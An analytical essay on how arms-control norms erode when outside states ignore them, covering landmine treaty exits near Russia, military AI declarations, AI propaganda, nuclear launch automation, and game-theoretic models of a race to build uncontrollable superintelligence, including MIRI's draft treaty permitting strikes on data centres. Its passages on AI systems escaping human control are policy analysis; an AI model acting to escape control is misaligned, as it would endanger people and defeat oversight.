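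Reversing its land mine policy does not seem to have harmed the Pentagon much. *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald, quotes criticism from former senator Patrick Leahy, the Arms Control Association and Human Rights Watch, none of whom could penalize the Pentagon for the decision. Leahy said the policy "invites other nations to do the same".

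### What fell on Iran

American forces may have used air-dropped mines within four months of the memo. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the new Landmine Monitor's finding that visual evidence from March 2026 "indicates US forces may have used" Gator anti-vehicle mines in or near populated areas of Iran.

The treaty permits such mines, but the Gator system can also scatter antipersonnel ones. In its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked the Pentagon whether it had used the system and which munitions it had dropped. The Philadelphia Inquirer found no sign of antipersonnel mines in the pictures. The National reports that the Monitor lists the United States only as "possibly" a new user.

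If American crews loaded the dispensers with only anti-vehicle mines, they left out the one component the treaty forbids, just after Hegseth had made it easier to use. That would be strong evidence for Bower's argument. But the planners may have wanted to stop vehicles and seen no use for the other mines, or the photographers may not have found every type that fell.

### Restraint, or no need for mines

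The strongest objection to the American case is that the United States gave up something it hardly wanted. After 1991 it mostly fought insurgents or much weaker armies, and it was usually the side moving forward. Minefields get in the way of an advancing army. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that some Gulf War commanders had been reluctant to use mines for fear of hitting their own troops or slowing them down. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told the Washington Post that the country faces no threat for which mines are useful on balance. That is an argument against the memo, but it is also a reason to give the earlier restraint less credit.

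Korea supports this objection. Obama and Biden both exempted the peninsula from their limits on the weapon, where the American military thought it would need it to hold ground against a large army if North Korea invaded.

The dates also complicate Bower's account, because Congress banned exports five years before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused the ban. Leahy, who led the push for the ban, also took part in the 1997 negotiations. American restraint and the treaty probably grew out of the same campaign, and the American export ban may have helped that campaign in other countries.

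Lack of need only partly explains this restraint. The United States could have left unneeded mines in storage and said nothing, but it destroyed working mines, changed the design of Spider, and wrote public rules that later critics could hold it to. In 2003 it also invaded Iraq, whose army had tanks, without using the antipersonnel mines it had available in the region. The norm seems to have influenced governments when mines offered a modest advantage, but much less when they expected a hard defensive war.

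Even that modest influence can matter later, because factories close and stocks shrink. The National reports that Finland plans to start producing a million antipersonnel mines in 2028, two years after it left the treaty. Polish manufacturers could begin by the end of 2026. If an ordinary export market had still existed, either country might have bought mines within months. The delay comes from a shortage that the ban helped create, rather than from moral objections.

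### What adaptation to AI norms would look like

For autonomous weapons, the same effect would appear in the rules of states that reject the coalition's texts. The Pentagon might require a person to confirm every human target, for instance, or China might refuse to export software that selects people to attack. A government accused of an unlawful drone strike might answer that a person had checked the target, even though it had never promised such a check.

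Similar wording alone does not show that a coalition influenced a state outside it. The American directive on autonomous weapons already called for "appropriate" human judgement in November 2012, before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began and more than ten years before the first REAIM summit. When the A Coruña endorsers chose the word "appropriate" in 2026, they moved closer to the language of the United States, which did not endorse their text. The United States probably influenced the coalition here more than the reverse.

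American diplomats have also used the shared duty to protect civilians to argue for autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, they proposed that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and so reduce civilian harm. This argument resembles the claim about safer mines but leads to fewer concessions, because an officer can accept the duty to spare civilians and still conclude that a machine should choose the targets.

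China offers a clearer sign of adaptation, at least on paper. In a 2022 working paper, it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones and wrote that the acceptable ones must always remain under human control. Many treaty supporters, including the Red Cross, also want to ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. But China described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout the mission, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond what people expect. It adopted the coalition's two-part approach but defined the banned category so narrowly that almost nothing would fall into it. A drone with a working off switch, for example, would not be banned.

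By late 2026, neither country had clearly given up a useful autonomous weapon because of the coalition. The Pentagon insisted on using commercial AI for any lawful purpose, again replacing a specific limit with the general law. Neither country backed treaty negotiations in October, though both had let the expert group adopt its report in September. By preferring non-binding guidelines, the United States at least accepts that these weapons need some guidance of their own.

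Export rules have adapted little either. Since 2023 China has required licences to export some drones and has banned exports of civilian drones for military purposes. American controls on advanced chips are meant partly to slow China's military use of AI. Both sets of rules cover who gets the technology and what it is used for, but neither addresses whether a person approves the target.

The coalition could try to use its own purchases to influence manufacturers outside it, as the landmine treaty's members did without quite intending to. If Germany, Japan and Britain bought only drones that wait for a person's approval, American manufacturers would have a reason to build that step into their designs. The effect would be smaller than it was for mines, because the coalition has far fewer members, the Pentagon is a huge customer by itself, and a company that can change the approval step in software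 can cheaply sell each buyer a different version.

The closest match to Bower's pattern is the US position on human control of nuclear weapons. The United States voted against the 2025 UN resolution on the subject, although it had affirmed the principle with China in 2024 and Congress had written a similar one into that year's defence law. It accepted the substance but rejected the text, as it had partly done with landmines. But neither the United States nor China is likely to have wanted a machine that could start a nuclear war, so once again the outsiders agreed most readily to a limit that restricted little that they wanted to do.

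## How the danger of erosion differs between uses of AI

Governments accept limits on nuclear launch systems more readily than limits on drones, and some AI norms are also likely to be more threatened than others when states outside the coalition ignore them. The threat depends largely on whether a rival's use of AI makes a member's own use more valuable, giving the member a reason to match it. It also depends on whether a single user can cause the harm the norm is meant to prevent. If so, the norm can fail even if every member follows it.

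| Use of AI | Does a rival's use make one's own more valuable? | Can one user cause the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous drones and air defence | Yes, against mass attacks | No |
| Propaganda | Hardly | No |
| Nuclear launch decisions | Hardly | Yes |
| AI systems that could escape control | Probably | Yes |

These answers are rough. One army's drones can kill thousands of people, but other armies that hold back still spare the people they would have killed. A catastrophe that crosses borders can hit even states that followed every rule.

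A simple model shows why the number of users needed to cause harm matters so much. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models AI researchers deciding whether to follow an ethical guideline. Each starts with an endowment of 1, and those who follow the guideline give up part of it. If too few follow the guideline, everyone risks losing part of their endowment, including those who followed it.

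Suppose ten states each start with a payoff of 1. Following the norm lowers a state's payoff by 0.1, and the expected loss if the norm fails is 0.4. Two of the states are outsiders that never follow it. If the norm needs six followers and has exactly six, each of them gets 0.9 by following it and 0.6 by dropping out. If it needs all ten, it fails whatever the members do, so a member gets 0.5 by following it and 0.6 by giving up. In LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations, cooperation was most likely in small groups, when it required little sacrifice and people thought failure was very risky.

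Real dangers are rarely so all-or-nothing. If each state that ran a dangerous system added an independent 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the total chance would be about 40 percent with ten such states and about 10 percent with only the two outsiders. The members' restraint would greatly reduce the risk, although it could not make them safe.

### Speed in drone warfare

People who expect an arms race in autonomous weapons usually cite speed. In an August 2020 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, software from a small firm, Heron Systems, beat an F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. The software had perfect information about the other aircraft's position, which it would not have in a real fight. Still, it is easy to believe that machines can react faster than people.

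Even where speed is an advantage, though, an enemy that stops waiting for approval does not always give a state more incentive to do the same. Suppose two drone crews spot each other at the same moment, and whichever fires first survives. A crew that waits for approval always loses to one that does not, and equally fast crews have even chances. Dropping the approval step raises a crew's chance of survival from 50 to 100 percent if the enemy waits and from 0 to 50 percent if the enemy does not, a gain of 50 points in both cases.

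In this duel, the military gain from the weapon (B) is large and does not depend on what the rival does. Generals would want to drop the approval step even if every likely enemy kept it, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A government that fears certain defeat more than it values certain victory would feel more pressure to automate once the enemy had, so some incentive to match the enemy may remain.

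The case for a matching incentive is stronger in air defence, where an attacker can overwhelm a crew with many targets at once. A crew that can approve one target every ten seconds can handle six a minute. Automatic approval adds nothing against five drones a minute, but against 60 it could let the crew's battery engage another 54, if the battery had enough interceptors.

But the attacking drones do not have to be autonomous. In one night in September 2025, Russia launched about 800 drones at Ukraine, according to the Ukrainian air force, and most such drones fly to coordinates someone entered before launch. Decades earlier, navies had a similar reason to automate guns such as the Goalkeeper. An outsider could therefore fully comply with a norm of human control and still give members a strong reason to automate their defences. Jamming has also given Ukraine a reason to automate its strike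 drones.

The evidence that states have an incentive to match an enemy's use of AI is strongest where the target is a missile or a drone. Coalition members could relax the norm for those targets and still require a person to approve attacks on people. Fights between drone crews are a harder case, because the targets are people and acting faster may bring a large advantage whatever the enemy does.

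### Propaganda written by AI

A norm against AI-written propaganda should erode much less when outside states ignore it. If Russia floods Germany with false posts, Germany needs to find them and needs its citizens to distrust them, and running its own campaign in Russia would not remove any of the posts.

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) expected language models to make propaganda cheaper, bring in more propagandists and make campaigns harder to detect, since investigators often find them by spotting copied text. They considered it an open question whether governments would develop norms against this use, but suggested that a coalition of states that agreed not to use language models for propaganda could penalize those that did not comply.

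No group of states appears to have made that promise since. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that groups in Russia, China and Iran and a company in Israel had used its models in covert campaigns, but none seemed to have gained much of an audience as a result. Governments have punished some propagandists, but not for using AI. In July 2023 the European Union sanctioned Russians and Russian companies behind a campaign that cloned the websites of European news outlets. Cooperation also weakened in April 2025, when the US State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation.

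The advantage members would give up looks modest. Goldstein and four other researchers later showed Americans either real foreign propaganda or articles on the same themes written by the language model GPT-3. About 44 percent agreed with the main claim after reading the AI's version and 47 percent after reading the original, compared with 24 percent of those who read neither. The AI saved labour but did not persuade better than human propagandists, though newer models may.

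Governments sometimes answer propaganda with their own. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had secretly spread posts in the Philippines disparaging China's Covid vaccine, partly in reply to Chinese claims that blamed America for the pandemic. This did not protect any American from Chinese propaganda, so the motive was closer to retaliation than to military need. A ministry that wanted to do the same with a language model could call it public diplomacy. If members ever agree on a norm against AI propaganda, this kind of relabeling is probably a bigger danger to it than open imitation of Russia.

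### Nuclear launch decisions

A state that lets a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons takes on the risk that the machine will be wrong. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An automatic system might have treated the alarm as real.

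A rival's decision to automate its launch system does little to change the case against automating. Suppose automatic launch adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of starting a war by mistake, and removes a 1 in 10,000 chance that an enemy destroys the government before it can respond. Automating then adds more risk than it removes. If a rival automates too, the state faces a new danger from the rival's mistakes, but its own automatic launcher would not reduce that danger, because the threat of retaliation can deter a leader who is considering an attack but not a computer that has misread a radar signal. Two automatic systems might also set each other off.

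This may be why states have made promises about nuclear launch that they refuse to make about drones. The pledge that the United States, Britain and France made at the 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on 16 November 2024 covers only the decision itself, not the warnings and assessments a president would rely on.

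Russia joined neither statement and appears to have made no comparable public pledge. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system in the 1980s because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. By most accounts, once leaders switched it on, Perimeter gave officers in a bunker the authority to launch if it detected nuclear explosions and could not reach the high command. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

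The Soviet Perimeter system shows that a state may want some automation when it doubts that its government would survive the first minutes of a war. North Korea has a similar fear, and its 2022 nuclear law calls for an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers its command system, though this may mean standing orders to officers rather than a machine that launches by itself. The United States, Britain and France have less need for such arrangements because their submarines are hard to find and can wait for orders.

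Members can therefore keep this norm whatever Russia does, but a false alarm in Moscow could still kill millions of people in countries that keep it. Within the coalition, the norm is more likely to erode through the use of AI to sort warning data. This could leave a president with as little basis for disagreeing with the AI as an air defence supervisor who has ten seconds to approve a target.

### The race to build advanced AI

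Some researchers fear that developers will build AI systems that people cannot control. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every kind of thinking. One developer building such a system might be enough to cause a global disaster. No group of states has yet agreed to limit how capable its AI may become, so the evidence here comes from models of how rivals would behave.

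*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), one of the earliest models of an AI race, considers several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

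Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by εse/μ. But the cut also makes the victory it already had a 1/n chance of winning less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

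With μ at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% |

The model by Armstrong and his co-authors can show what happens when a coalition member promises complete safety and an outsider promises nothing, although they did not study coalitions themselves. With two teams and enmity 1, an outsider that knows about the promise does best by choosing a safety level of about 0.82, because it needs to give up only a little safety to beat such a cautious rival. The outsider then wins two thirds of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 12 percent instead of 50.

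The member also gains by committing itself, because its chance of building an AI that works rises from 25 to 33 percent, even though it loses the race more often. But the promise is hard to keep. Once the outsider has settled at 0.82, the member would do better by dropping to about 0.70. The outsider would then respond, and they would undercut each other until both were back at 0.5. Outside defection can therefore erode the norm here even though both sides want to avoid a disaster.

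All of this assumes that the outsider understands the danger. If it thinks disaster is impossible, it will take no precautions. It then always beats the careful member, and in this model a disaster is certain.

### Whether rivals would slow down

Armstrong and his colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In the two-team example, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that secrecy makes restraint harder. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can speed up or pause whenever they like. A firm that sees its rival speeding up can respond, and the threat of that response discourages cheating. If firms can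 hide new capabilities for a while, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Suppose racing raises both firms' profits by 20 percent a year and safety advances at half the racing speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, their profits grow by only 10 percent a year, but they avoid the risk. Both are better off slowing down if racing brings a yearly risk of disaster above about 10 percent.

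Fudenberg and Koh found that firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either outcome can last, as in an assurance game, and each firm will slow down only if it expects the other to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh suggest their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

The rivals in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. A state that is sure its rival will go ahead cannot escape a shared catastrophe by waiting, so a worse catastrophe gives it no more reason to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that pauses reduces the risk.

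A government may be wrong to feel so sure that its rival will race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build AI as capable as people is against a state's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, a government that speeds up because it expects China to do so may help create the race it feared.

### When a member would break its promise

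Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips that could prove how people had used them, worked out when two powers would keep an agreement on advanced AI. They set the value of keeping it at 1. Let W be the value of winning a race, d the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that whoever cheats first goes on to win. Losing the race is worth 0, the same as catastrophe. Neither side gains by cheating if

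W × (1 − d) × q < 1

With W at 1.5 and d at 10 percent, cheating pays only if the cheat has at least a 74 percent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think that fast detection would keep the chance nearer to 50 percent, since the other side could respond quickly. If winning is worth 2, however, 56 percent is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Raising the risk of catastrophe to a third would push the figure back up to 75 percent. By this inequality, cheating never pays once d exceeds 1 − 1/W, which is a third when W is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/W, which seems to be a slip.)

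This analysis covers a member that cheats in secret. The problem is different when an outsider races openly, because the members can no longer get the peaceful outcome worth 1. If losing is as bad as catastrophe, joining the race can't leave a member worse off.

The result changes if losing is bearable. Suppose losing is worth 0.6, winning is worth 1.5, and the outsider racing alone carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. A member that stays out has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If it joins with an even chance of winning, its expected payoff is 1.05 provided no catastrophe happens. It should stay out only if joining would raise the total risk of catastrophe above about 54 percent. If it trusted the outsider enough to value losing at 0.9, that threshold would fall to 40 percent.

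A member should therefore find it easier to hold back when the outsider is an ally. The opposite may be true of drones, because members seem more willing to copy their allies' weapons than their enemies'.

### Coercing outsiders

If one outsider can cause the catastrophe, members may want to do more than keep the norm themselves. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would let members use force against non-members. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that believes AI development is on course for human extinction.

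The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and would monitor runs above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to non-members. Non-members could still rent computing power in members' data centres, where inspectors would check how they used it. Scher and colleagues see access to chips as a reason to join. They also encourage members to work together to find dangerous projects in non-member countries.

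If a non-member seemed to be building superintelligence, members would usually start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. That member would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the treaty's council would review the attack.

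Under MIRI's draft, a state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and accept that members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. The landmine treaty, by contrast, lets a state leave and then buy mines. In the condition for staying, MIRI's draft lowers B by taking away the chips and raises S by adding the threat of force.

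Control over chips makes this plan somewhat plausible. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential type of machine, and that two or three companies dominate memory chips. They acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain.

### Objections to the MIRI draft

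The plan depends on the world's two strongest AI powers, which have both stayed outside the newest declaration on military AI. If they don't join, a coalition would have to put pressure on them. South Korea, for example, makes much of the memory that AI chips need, but it seems very unlikely to cut off the United States, which helps defend it against North Korea. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist, but they think leaders would find it if they understood the danger. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information.

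Controls on chips would also weaken as AI research advanced. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developers need about three times less computing each year to reach a given level of capability. Sixteen H100 chips would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. After four years of progress at that rate, the same chips could reach the same capability in about nine days. The draft therefore also bans some research, and members would have to monitor researchers to enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues respond to the complaint that this invites authoritarian government by arguing that letting a handful of people control a superintelligence would be worse.

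The legal basis for attacking an outsider, which has broken no promise, is weak. Scher and colleagues cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack. Many lawyers would accept a strike to prevent an imminent attack, but far fewer would accept one on a data centre that might produce something dangerous in two years.

Escalation is the most serious danger. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated the risk of war as high in a world where states slow each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They were unsure that such a world would be stable, because each state would need to see its rivals' projects and be able to damage them. They preferred a negotiated halt and rated its risk of war as low. Yet under the MIRI draft, members would fall back on the same threat against any state that refuses to join.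 The promise not to retaliate offers little protection here, because it binds only members and the state under attack would be an outsider.

The attacker could also be mistaken. A member may act on evidence it considers credible, and in an emergency it may act before trying anything milder. The council might conclude only after the attack that the data centre was designing medicines.

Past efforts to stop countries from building nuclear weapons offer limited reassurance. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents, but American forces were operating against Iran again within a year. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear work in secret. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Treaty members could threaten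 a weak state more credibly, but such a state is also unlikely to build superintelligence first. Bombing a data centre in Russia or China could start the kind of war that the treaty's supporters also want to prevent.

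## What evidence would tell the mechanisms apart

The best way to protect a norm depends on why members are giving it up. If Estonia drops a weapons ban because it fears an invasion, its allies could help by stationing more troops there. Troops would do little about a government that is copying its neighbours, or one whose lawyers have found a convenient reading of the rule. But these causes tend to occur together, and a member's withdrawal can look the same whatever the cause.

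### States that never needed the weapon

States choose which treaties to join, so a treaty's members are not a fair sample of all states. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states mostly keep their treaties because they sign ones that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. One example comes from the International Monetary Fund, whose members can accept a duty not to restrict everyday international payments, such as those for imports. States that accept the duty rarely impose such restrictions, and Beth Simmons concluded that the duty held them back. In 2005 Jana von Stein found that much of the difference between these states and others came from the kind of state that accepts the duty. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared states that had accepted it with otherwise similar states that had not, and still found that the duty had an effect.

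The landmine treaty, too, probably attracted mainly states with little use for mines. Six of Russia's 14 land neighbours (Azerbaijan, China, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Mongolia and North Korea) are not among the 166 parties listed in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*. That is 43 percent of the neighbours, compared with about 13 percent of other countries. China and North Korea are unlikely to have kept their mines for fear of Russia, but the pattern is roughly what one would expect if states with dangerous borders tend to stay out. The members' adherence is therefore weak evidence that a norm can survive when states outside the treaty ignore it.

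Screening can also make a norm look weaker than it is. A state that joins despite having a dangerous neighbour probably values the ban more than most states in its position. If it still leaves, the pressure on it was probably severe, and milder defection by outsiders might not harm the norm.

### A threat that causes both

A rising threat can also lead both the outsider to ignore the norm and the members to retreat from it. Suppose that in three years out of ten, a rival masses troops on a member's border and fields a forbidden weapon, and the member relaxes its own limits. The weapon and the retreat coincide perfectly, yet the troops alone could explain the retreat. To separate the effect of the weapon from that of the troops, a researcher would need a year in which the rival either fielded the weapon or massed troops, but not both.

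Where such years are missing, the details of a retreat from the norm can help tell the mechanisms apart. They differ in who would weaken first, what reasons officials would give, and what would happen once the danger passes.

| Mechanism | Who weakens first | Reasons they give | If the threat falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military disadvantage | Members likely to fight the outsider | The enemy's forces or weapons | Restraint should return, at least partly |
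| Public opinion | Democracies where the outsider's weapons are in the news | Voters' wishes, soldiers' lives | Restraint returns slowly, as the news fades |
| Imitation | Members close to states that already use the weapon, even if no enemy threatens them | Respectable armies do it too | Little change while those armies keep using it |
| Dilution | Members with vague rules and an army that wants the weapon | "We still comply" | The loose reading stays as a precedent |

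Dilution overlaps with the other mechanisms in the table, because fear, voters or allies could each lead a government's lawyers to look for a loophole. Officials also choose their reasons partly for effect. A minister who is copying an ally will probably still talk about the enemy, so stated reasons are stronger evidence when they are awkward for the government that gives them.

### Russia's neighbours and the landmine treaty

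Eight of the 166 parties share a land border with Russia. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left, Ukraine declared a suspension, and Norway and Belarus stayed. The UN records no withdrawal by any of the other 158.

If five parties had left at random, the chance that all five bordered Russia would be about 1 in 18 million. That figure overstates the evidence because the five acted together. If we treat their exits as a single decision by one randomly chosen party, the chance that the party bordered Russia would be 8 in 166, or about 1 in 21. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these figures, and even the weaker one suggests that being near Russia mattered.

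The pattern counts against the idea that Russia's example loosened the norm everywhere, since officials in Peru could read about Russian minefields as easily as officials in Poland could. It fits military disadvantage well, but it also fits imitation among neighbours, as well as public opinion if voters near Russia paid more attention to the war.

Reluctance to join doesn't by itself explain why states left the treaty. Poland signed in 1997 and took fifteen years to ratify. When Lithuania signed in 1999, it declared that it would ratify only once the conditions for carrying out the treaty were in place. But Greece made almost the same declaration and has stayed. Greece and its old rival Turkey both completed their membership on 25 September 2003, as one would expect of two states in an assurance game. Turkey, Greece's most likely enemy, has been bound by the treaty ever since, while Russia,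 Lithuania's most likely enemy, never joined.

### Whether Russia's mines mattered apart from its army

Russia's invasion and its mass use of mines began together, so their effects cannot be separated by timing, but other borders offer a rough comparison. Myanmar and Iran are also outside the treaty and still lay mines. Bangladesh and Thailand border Myanmar, and Afghanistan, Iraq, Turkey and Turkmenistan border Iran. All six are treaty members, and none has left.

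This suggests that living beside a non-member that uses mines is not enough to make a member leave. But the comparison is loose, because neither Myanmar nor Iran has mined nearly as heavily as Russia, and few people expect Myanmar's army to invade Thailand. A better test would be a member whose neighbour mines as heavily as Russia does but poses no danger of invasion, though there may be no such case.

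The Finnish government's proposal to parliament on leaving the treaty is more helpful evidence. Four Nordic Red Cross leaders, writing for the ICRC, quote it as putting the military significance of antipersonnel mines today at "largely the same as before joining". In terms of the condition for staying, Finland was reporting that B had hardly changed. This is more credible than a speech because it was an awkward admission for a government that wanted the weapon back. It suggests that Finland's reason for leaving was a higher risk of war, rather than any extra value that mines gained because Russia used them.

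Military advice in the Baltic states is harder to reconcile with the idea that military need drove the exits from the mine ban treaty, since generals should then have been the first to ask for them. In 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving, and their commander argued that "far more efficient and modern weapon systems" existed (Ivanova 2026, *Eastern Europe, Divided by a Mine Wall*). Estonian officers also thought their country could defend itself without leaving.

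The generals may have changed their minds by the spring of 2025, as the war went on and American protection looked less certain. Or politicians may have wanted the exit for its own sake. ICDS argues that announcing it publicly helped to deter Russia by showing that these countries were ready to fight. A government that mainly wanted to send that message would publicize its exit but might buy few mines. This fits Latvia, where Ivanova found no reported plans to make or acquire any as of February 2026. It doesn't fit Poland and Finland, which plan to acquire large numbers of them. So the five may have left together for somewhat different reasons.

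### Norway and Belarus

Norway borders Russia and stayed in the treaty, so a land border with Russia does not force a member out. But Norway differs from Finland in too many ways to say which difference kept it in. Its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the Arctic, while Finland's runs for more than 1,300 kilometres. Norway has belonged to NATO since 1949 and Finland only since 2023. Norway also hosted the conference that adopted the treaty and ratified it in 1998, before any of Russia's other neighbours. It may have stayed because it is less exposed to Russia, or because leaving would mean giving up a treaty it helped create.

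Belarus borders Russia but has little reason to fear a Russian invasion, because the two are allies. A shared border is therefore a poor measure of a state's exposure, which depends on whom its government expects to fight. For Belarus, the likely enemies are to the west and south, and they are turning to mines. Poland, Lithuania and Latvia have left the mine ban treaty, and Ivanova, who works at a Belarusian think tank, reports that Ukraine has laid tens of thousands of mines, some of them antipersonnel, along its border with Belarus.

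Belarus is therefore the closest test of the matching incentive. Three of its neighbours freed themselves to use mines and a fourth was already laying them, yet as of February 2026 Belarus had shown no sign of leaving the mine ban treaty. It had destroyed 3.4 million mines by 2017, so it would need new ones. If seeing a rival take up mines were a strong reason to want one's own, Belarus should have shown some sign of considering leaving.

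Belarus is still a flawed test. It may have kept the rule only because Russia, which protects it, never accepted the rule and could lay mines there itself in a war. Staying in the treaty also lets a government with a very poor reputation in Europe look better than its critics while giving up almost nothing.

### The debate in Denmark, Norway and Sweden

A better comparison may soon be available. In December 2025, opposition parties in the Danish parliament proposed leaving the landmine treaty, which they called "naïve". The foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, replied that there was nothing naïve about wanting a world where the rules of war apply. Members of parliament in Norway and Sweden have also called for withdrawal. The Red Cross leaders, who want all three countries to stay, think the five exits led to these debates. If they are right, this is imitation, but fear of Russia could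 have started the same debates without the exits.

Norway, Denmark and Sweden had not left by late November 2026. Only Norway has a land border with Russia, so the order of any exits would help tell the causes apart. If Norway left alone, that would support exposure as the cause. If Denmark or Sweden left while Norway stayed, imitation or pressure from allies would become more likely, although Denmark has some exposure because it has sent troops to help defend Latvia. If all three announced their exit in the same month, the causes would be as hard to separate as they were for the first five.

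The reasons they give would also help tell the mechanisms apart. Nordic critics often argue that the treaty makes it harder to fight alongside allies that are outside it. The Red Cross leaders reply that most NATO members still belong to the treaty, and that armies already manage such differences. In a joint operation, for instance, a national officer known as a red card holder can refuse a target on behalf of their government. If Denmark left and cited this problem, the cause would be the conduct of allies outside the treaty more than Russia's actions.

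Denmark could also stay and loosen its reading of the rule. Australia, Britain, Canada, the Czech Republic and Poland all declared on joining that merely taking part in operations with non-members did not count as forbidden assistance. Australia also reserved the right to guard a non-member's personnel while they do what the treaty forbids. If Denmark adopted the Australian reading now, that would be dilution. But Australia's reading dates from 1999, and a researcher who first came across it in 2026 might mistake it for something new, so any study of dilution needs a record of how each member read the rule when it joined.

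Public opinion gives the Danish government little reason to leave the treaty banning antipersonnel mines. In a survey by the Danish Red Cross, 70 percent of Danes wanted a ban on using them. If Denmark left anyway, its politicians would be leading voters. But the Danish Red Cross campaigns for the treaty, and a few months of argument about Russia might lower support for the ban.

### The missing names at A Coruña

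The political declarations on military AI allow a similar exercise, with weaker data. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the number of states that supported the Seoul text (61) but not their names. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) named the 57 endorsers of the text from The Hague, so its list is a more useful starting point for a comparison.

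Of those 57 states, 33 had also endorsed the A Coruña text by July 2026, and 24 had not. The total fell only to 45 because 12 states that were not on the Dutch list had endorsed it, including Ukraine, Pakistan, Austria and Kenya.

The 24 missing states are a mixed group. The United States and China are the best known. Seven others belong to NATO (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia), and another seven are Arab, including Jordan, Qatar and Iraq. The remaining eight include Malaysia, Serbia, Rwanda and El Salvador.

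| Possible reason | Who should be missing | What the 2026 list shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They followed Washington | Close American allies | 24 of the other 31 NATO members endorsed, as did Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines |
| They feared a rival | States that Russia threatens | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are missing, but Finland, Norway, Georgia and Ukraine endorsed |
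| Low priority or slow paperwork | Small states, or states far from the debate | Many of the 24 fit, and ten states signed after the summit |

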